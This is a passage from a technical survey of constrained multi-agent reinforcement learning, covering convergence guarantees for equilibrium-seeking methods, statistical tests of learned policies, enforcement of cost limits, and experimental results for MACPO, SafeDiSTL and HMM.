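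*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) allows the agents to share a state. In a convex Markov game, an agent's objective can be a curved function of its occupancy measure, such as a bonus for visiting many different states. Each agent updates its policy by following the gradient of its objective. The sets of feasible policies are fixed, so this avoids the quasi-variational inequality that occupancy measures would create. A small extra term stabilises the learning. In one version, one agent takes many steps for each step of the other, and finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes on the order of 1/ε^5.5 iterations. In a simpler version, the agents alternate single steps, and it takes on the order of 1/ε⁶. Both guarantees apply to the best policy pair found during the run.

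These games have no cost thresholds, but one could try to replace a threshold with a squared penalty for exceeding it. In a zero-sum game, agent 2's penalty is a gain for agent 1. If agent 1 can influence agent 2's cost, agent 1 has a reason to push agent 2 over the limit, and agent 1's objective is no longer convex. The theorem therefore applies only if the penalized agent's opponent can't influence the cost. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) extends the model to more general objectives, but its learning results are for potential games.

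*On the Convergence of Discrete-Time Primal-Dual Algorithm for Distributed GNE Seeking* (2026) proves convergence for games without states under nonlinear coupled constraints. It extends earlier guarantees for continuous-time methods to methods that update in discrete steps, as any computer implementation must. Applying the algorithm to a Markov game would still require a way to learn the transitions.

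## Judging a learned policy

A convergence proof may apply to the last policy of a run, to some unidentified policy from the run, or only to an average. The table compares the main methods that have such a proof. Rates omit constants and logarithms, and n is the number of agents.

| Method | Class of game | What the agents reach | What they need | Rate | Policies covered | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
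| CA-CMPG, Alatur and colleagues | potential, shared constraints | ε-approximate Nash | turns, a feasible start | 2nH/ε rounds with a known model; 1/ε³ samples with a simulator, 1/ε⁵ without | the last one | none |
| iProxCMPG, Jordan and colleagues | potential, shared cost | ε-approximate Nash | own actions, rewards and costs, the state, a start with slack | 1/ε⁴ steps with exact gradients; 1/ε⁷ samples | some policy in the run, with samples only in expectation | none for that policy, with samples only in expectation |
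| Barrier method, Jordan and Kamgarpour | one-shot potential, concave rewards | ε-approximate Nash | exact gradients, a start with slack | 1/ε³ steps | some policy in the run | none for any policy |
| Multipliers, Feng and colleagues | potential, one shared constraint | small expected gain from deviating | a solver for unconstrained potential games | 1/ε⁵ samples claimed | a randomly drawn round | small only for the average cost |
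| Multipliers, Chen, Ma and Zhou | general, finite horizon | small expected gain from modifying recommendations | a solver for correlated equilibria | 1/ε⁴ samples claimed | a randomly drawn round | small only for the average cost |
| Alternating equilibria, Das and colleagues | general, long-run averages | approximate Nash in policies that vary over time | a Nash solver, observed costs | no rate | the whole sequence | none in the long-run average |
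| Generalized Lagrangian, Ding and colleagues | zero-sum, separate states, shared budget | low regret against one equilibrium | the other agent's occupancy measure | total of order √T in T episodes | all episodes together | net total of order √T |
| Stage-by-stage programs, McMahan | finite horizon, anytime budgets | correlated equilibrium | the full model, accumulated costs | polynomial time if few different totals can occur | the computed policy | none in any run |

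The rates count different things, so they are hard to compare. For example, Jordan and colleagues prove a rate of 1/ε⁷, but Feng and colleagues write that their own 1/ε⁵ matches that result. The older *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* gives no rate. It proves that the policies eventually come close to the correlated equilibria of the game with penalties, but these equilibria may be infeasible.

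### What the guarantees leave open

The theorems for iProxCMPG and the barrier method guarantee that some policy in the run is an approximate equilibrium, but they don't identify which one. Researchers call this best-iterate convergence. The proof for iProxCMPG shows that, with exact gradients, a proximal step whose length is of order ε leads to an approximate equilibrium, so the agents can choose the policy reached by the shortest step. Each agent knows only how far its own policy moved, so the agents would have to share these distances to identify the shortest step.

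Agents that can't share them can draw a few policies at random and test each one. This is likely to work because every long step raises the potential substantially, which limits the average squared length of the steps. At most a tenth of the steps can have a squared length more than ten times that average.

A guarantee in expectation averages over the randomness of learning. If a quantity can't be negative and its expected value is at most ε, it exceeds 10ε with probability at most 1/10. But an agent's gain from its best feasible deviation can be negative, because the current policy may be infeasible and earn more than any feasible one. Positive and negative gains can then cancel in the average, as they did for the agent that alternated between always and never taking a shortcut.

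When a multiplier method alternates between (2,2) and (1,1), averaging each agent's action probabilities gives p = q = 1/2, which earns 2.75 instead of 3.5.

There are also two ways to average a violation over K rounds:

- the excess of the average cost, max(0, (1/K) Σₖ [C(πₖ) − α]);
- the average excess, (1/K) Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − α).

If the agents alternate equally between (2,2) and (1,1), the first quantity is zero and the second is 1/4. Zaccaria and colleagues bound the first quantity for a single agent with incomplete observations. Their proof compares the multipliers with the same fixed value in every round, which avoids the error in the proofs by Feng and colleagues and by Chen, Ma and Zhou.

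Bounds on the second quantity, called strong violation, exist for one agent. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) tightens the threshold by a margin that shrinks during learning. Strong violation then stays nearly constant as the number of episodes grows, and the last policy converges. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) covers convergence of the last policy for two competing agents without cost constraints. None of the multiplier methods for constrained games in the table has a bound on strong violation or a guarantee that the last policy converges.

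### Testing a policy directly

Whatever the guarantee, one can test the policy that the agents will actually use:

1. Freeze the joint policy, run it many times and estimate every expected cost with a confidence interval. Accept a constraint as satisfied only if the upper end of the interval is at or below the threshold.
2. For each agent, keep the others' policies fixed and find the best policy that satisfies the constraints.
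3. Report the largest gain and the largest constraint violation as separate numbers.

At p = q = 0.70 in the two-agent game, the cost is 0.49, which leaves a slack of 0.01, and the reward is 3.07. With agent 2 fixed at 0.70, agent 1 can raise p to 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.714. This increases the reward to about 3.086, a gain of 0.016. Agent 2 can gain the same amount, so the pair is a feasible 0.016-approximate equilibrium.

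Someone who doesn't know the model needs many runs to establish this. If the cost of a run lies between 0 and B, Hoeffding's inequality implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is at most

Ĉ + B √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)),

where Ĉ is the average cost in N runs. Here B = 1. At 95% confidence, the added term falls just below 0.01 after 15,000 runs, which is enough if the estimate comes out at 0.49. With k constraints, using δ/k for each keeps the total error probability at δ. At p = q = 1/√2, the cost equals the threshold exactly, so more runs won't reliably confirm feasibility. A policy that must pass such a test therefore needs some slack.

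Estimating the gain can take even more runs. If the tester runs the old and new policies separately, it takes about 113,000 runs of each to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.004, a quarter of the gain. If both policies are run with the same random numbers, they choose different actions in only 1.4% of the runs, and about 2,750 pairs of runs are enough.

The estimate of the deviation's cost also has to be accurate. If the tester mistakenly lets agent 1 raise the cost to 0.51, the measured gain doubles to 0.031.

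In a small game with a known model, a linear program finds the best deviation exactly. In a large game, one would have to train a deviating agent, perhaps several times from different starting points. Training can miss the best deviation, so the measured gain is only a lower bound. For an upper bound, choose any price λ ≥ 0 and solve the deviating agent's unconstrained problem. With the others fixed, its best feasible reward is at most

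max [ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ(C(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − α) ],

where the maximum is over all its policies πᵢ. At p = q = 0.70, a price of 1.5 gives a maximum of 3.10, so no feasible deviation gains more than 0.03. The ideal price, 11/7, gives the exact answer. Each agent's own problem has no duality gap if it has slack, so this works even though the joint problem has a gap.

If the tester tries many policies from one training run and keeps the best, the final report should use new test runs. Otherwise it will favour policies that were merely lucky in the first test.

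The results for several policies show why gain and violation should stay separate:

| Policy | Common reward | Cost | Violation | Best feasible gain | Best gain if one agent ignores the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = q = 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p = q = 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| p = q = 0.70 | 3.07 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.33 |
| p = q = 1/√2 | 3.086 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| p = q = 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | −1 | 0 |

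At p = q = 1, where both agents always play action 2, the best feasible response lowers the reward from 4 to 3, so the measured gain is −1. Ranking policies by gain alone would put this one first, although its cost is twice the threshold. Replacing negative gains with zero makes it look like an exact equilibrium. Adding gain and violation gives −0.5, which still ranks it ahead of the true equilibria.

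### What an equilibrium does not enforce

The last column is for agents that ignore the constraint. At p = q = 1/√2, such an agent can always play action 2. This deviation, which only the constraint rules out, raises the reward by about 0.33 and the cost from 0.50 to 0.71.

Agent 2's reaction might discourage agent 1 from always playing action 2. If agent 1 does so, agent 2 must lower q to 1/2 to respect the limit, and the reward falls to 3, which is less than both agents earned before. But agent 2 may prefer to leave the constraint violated, since lowering q reduces its reward from about 3.41 to 3.

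Something outside the game must therefore enforce the constraint. One option is to fine each agent for any expected cost above the threshold. At p = q = 1/√2, a fine of at least 3 − √2 ≈ 1.59 per unit of excess removes the gain from deviating. The fine must apply only to the excess. If an authority instead charges a fixed amount every time the agents play (2,2), they pay for permitted costs as well. With the other agent at 1/√2, an agent then prefers to always play action 2 if the charge is below 1.59 and to never play it if the charge is above 1.59.

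To fine only the excess, someone has to estimate the expected cost over many runs. In 100 runs, compliant agents play (2,2) about 50 times on average. If one agent always plays action 2, the average rises to 71. A monitor that raises an alarm at 60 or more will accuse compliant agents about 3% of the time and miss the violation about 1% of the time. Detecting an increase in the frequency of (2,2) from 0.50 to 0.51 takes thousands of runs. To identify the violator, the monitor also needs to see each agent's actions.

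A designer can avoid monitoring by making violations physically impossible, for example with a controller that overrides unsafe commands. Some of the neural methods do this.

### Evidence from neural networks

Most applications have too many states for the methods in the table, so researchers train neural networks and judge them by experiment. *Multi-agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and Wen, 2021) formulated safe multi-agent learning as a constrained Markov game and proposed two methods that later work often uses as baselines. Both build on techniques that limit how much each update changes the policy.

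In the first, MACPO, the agents update one after another. Each agent estimates how a small change to its network would affect reward and cost, then takes the best step that should keep the cost within its limit. If there is no such step, it takes one that lowers the cost. The second, MAPPO-Lagrangian (MAPPO-L), adds multipliers to MAPPO, a common unconstrained method for training teams.

Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) note in *SafeDiSTL* that MACPO's theory bounds reward improvement and cost, but that sampling errors and approximations mean these bounds aren't guaranteed for every run of a practical network. Even the ideal bounds would not establish an equilibrium, because a feasible policy that never changes also keeps its reward from falling and its cost within the limit, even if an agent could gain a lot by deviating.

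#### Dividing a shared cost among agents

SafeDiSTL trains a team under a shared constraint and divides the cost among the agents by how strongly each one's actions affected the safety margin. The cost of an episode is its worst violation, so an agent incurs a new cost only when the violation exceeds its previous maximum. Zheng and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with six training seeds each. In one, three robots push a package around obstacles, and in another, four agents pass through narrow openings while staying within communication range. An episode is a safe success if the team reaches its goal without any violation.

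| Task | Method | Reward | Episodes with a violation | Safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle | MAPPO | 133.7 | 89.6% | 8.8% |
| | MACPO | 49.3 | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| | MAPPO-L | 105.5 | 66.6% | 7.0% |
| | SafeDiSTL | 125.8 | 18.0% | 35.6% |
| Transport, three obstacles | MAPPO | 106.5 | 97.4% | 1.0% |
| | MACPO | 48.7 | 92.5% | 0.0% |
| | MAPPO-L | 98.8 | 78.8% | 2.2% |
| | SafeDiSTL | 104.1 | 82.6% | 3.5% |
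| Navigation | MAPPO | 130.4 | 99.1% | 0.8% |
| | MACPO | 90.3 | 68.8% | 4.4% |
| | MAPPO-L | 114.1 | 43.4% | 32.8% |
| | SafeDiSTL | 125.1 | 45.3% | 43.9% |

SafeDiSTL had the most safe successes in every case, but with three obstacles it violated the constraint in more than four out of five episodes, slightly more often than MAPPO-L. Zheng and colleagues report that SafeDiSTL had up to 5.1 times as many safe successes as the constrained baselines. With one obstacle, however, unconstrained MAPPO did better than both of those baselines, and SafeDiSTL had about four times as many safe successes as MAPPO.

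In the third task, six controllers regulate traffic into a central region with a limit on the number of vehicles. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO, compared with 48% for MACPO and 43% for MAPPO-L. All three constrained methods almost eliminated the time above the limit.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from dividing the cost, because the methods also measure cost differently and, in transport and navigation, SafeDiSTL's agents share one network while MACPO and MAPPO-L train one for each agent. Zheng and colleagues tested variants of SafeDiSTL with equal shares. In transport with one obstacle, the best of these had only 5.6% safe successes, so unequal shares seem to matter a lot there. In traffic, a variant with equal shares completed more trips than SafeDiSTL (79% as many as MAPPO) and still spent only 0.5% as much time above the limit as MAPPO, so good results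 in that task evidently did not require unequal shares.

None of the reported measures shows how much one agent could gain by a feasible deviation. If all agents subtract the same multiple of the shared cost during training, each agent's gradient is part of the gradient of one common objective. But Zheng and colleagues point out that their divided costs don't generally give an unbiased estimate of the shared-cost gradient. Learning could therefore stop at a policy that some agent can still improve.

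#### Building the limit into the controller

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to keep a safe distance from obstacles and each other at every moment, which is stricter than a limit on expected cost. In its method, HMM, a neural network gives each agent a nearby target every eight time steps. A fixed controller then steers the agent towards the target and corrects any motion that would bring it too close.

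The controller adds a slack variable μ ≥ 0 to each safety condition h ≤ 0, where h depends on the distance to the other object. It keeps h + μ = 0, so h can't become positive. Guo and colleagues prove that agents which start safe remain safe in continuous time if a suitable control always exists and every agent observes its neighbours accurately.

HMM was tested on six navigation tasks with ground vehicles and drones. The reported results are the safety rate, which is the share of agents that stayed safe, and the success rate, which is the share that also reached their goals. Rewards are not reported. Simple steering towards the goal kept between 32% and 74% of the agents safe, depending on the task. Adding the controller raised this to between 97% and 99.6%, and adding the learned targets raised it to between 98.6% and 99.9%.

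The targets mattered more for success. They raised the success rate from 49% to 87% in a task where agents spread out to cover several goals, and from 43% to 94% in a drone task. When each ground vehicle had its own fixed goal, the rate rose only from 71% to 72%. The baselines were MAPPO-L, InforMARL with fixed or rising penalties, and DGPPO, which learns safety functions. HMM had better safety and success rates than all of them in the plotted results.

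Between 0.1% and 1.4% of the agents still violated the safety condition. Guo and colleagues give several reasons:

- The simulation moves in discrete steps.
- Each agent considers only its three nearest neighbours and obstacles.
- Too many conditions can become active at once for the controller to satisfy them all.
- Agents only estimate their neighbours' states.

These figures are per-agent rates, so the share of episodes with a violation can be higher. With three agents, a rate of 1.4% per agent could mean that up to 4.3% of episodes have a violation.

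The controller enforces the constraints from outside the game, but only if every agent uses it. The safety distance between two agents is calculated on the assumption that both can brake. If they approach each other at a relative speed v and each can decelerate at rate a, the braking allowance is v²/(4a). If only one of them brakes, the allowance must be v²/(2a), twice as much. An agent without the controller could therefore endanger one that has it.

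Guo and colleagues don't test for an equilibrium either. With the controller fixed, an agent could deviate only by choosing different targets, so the test would be simpler than usual. It would involve retraining one agent's target network without a cost constraint, while keeping the others fixed, and checking separately for the remaining violations.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) connects learning to equilibrium in theory, for agents with a common objective and shared constraints. The agents first take turns improving their safety policies to identify the states from which they can remain safe indefinitely. The method is meant to reach a generalized Nash equilibrium, which here means the same as a constrained Nash equilibrium. But if a network only approximates the required updates, training may stop at a policy that isn't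 an equilibrium, so the final policy would still need to be tested.

For SafeDiSTL, one could freeze the policies of two of the three transport robots and retrain the third under the same cost budget, then repeat this for each of the other two. Because the robots share one reward, any feasible gain found this way would also benefit the whole team.
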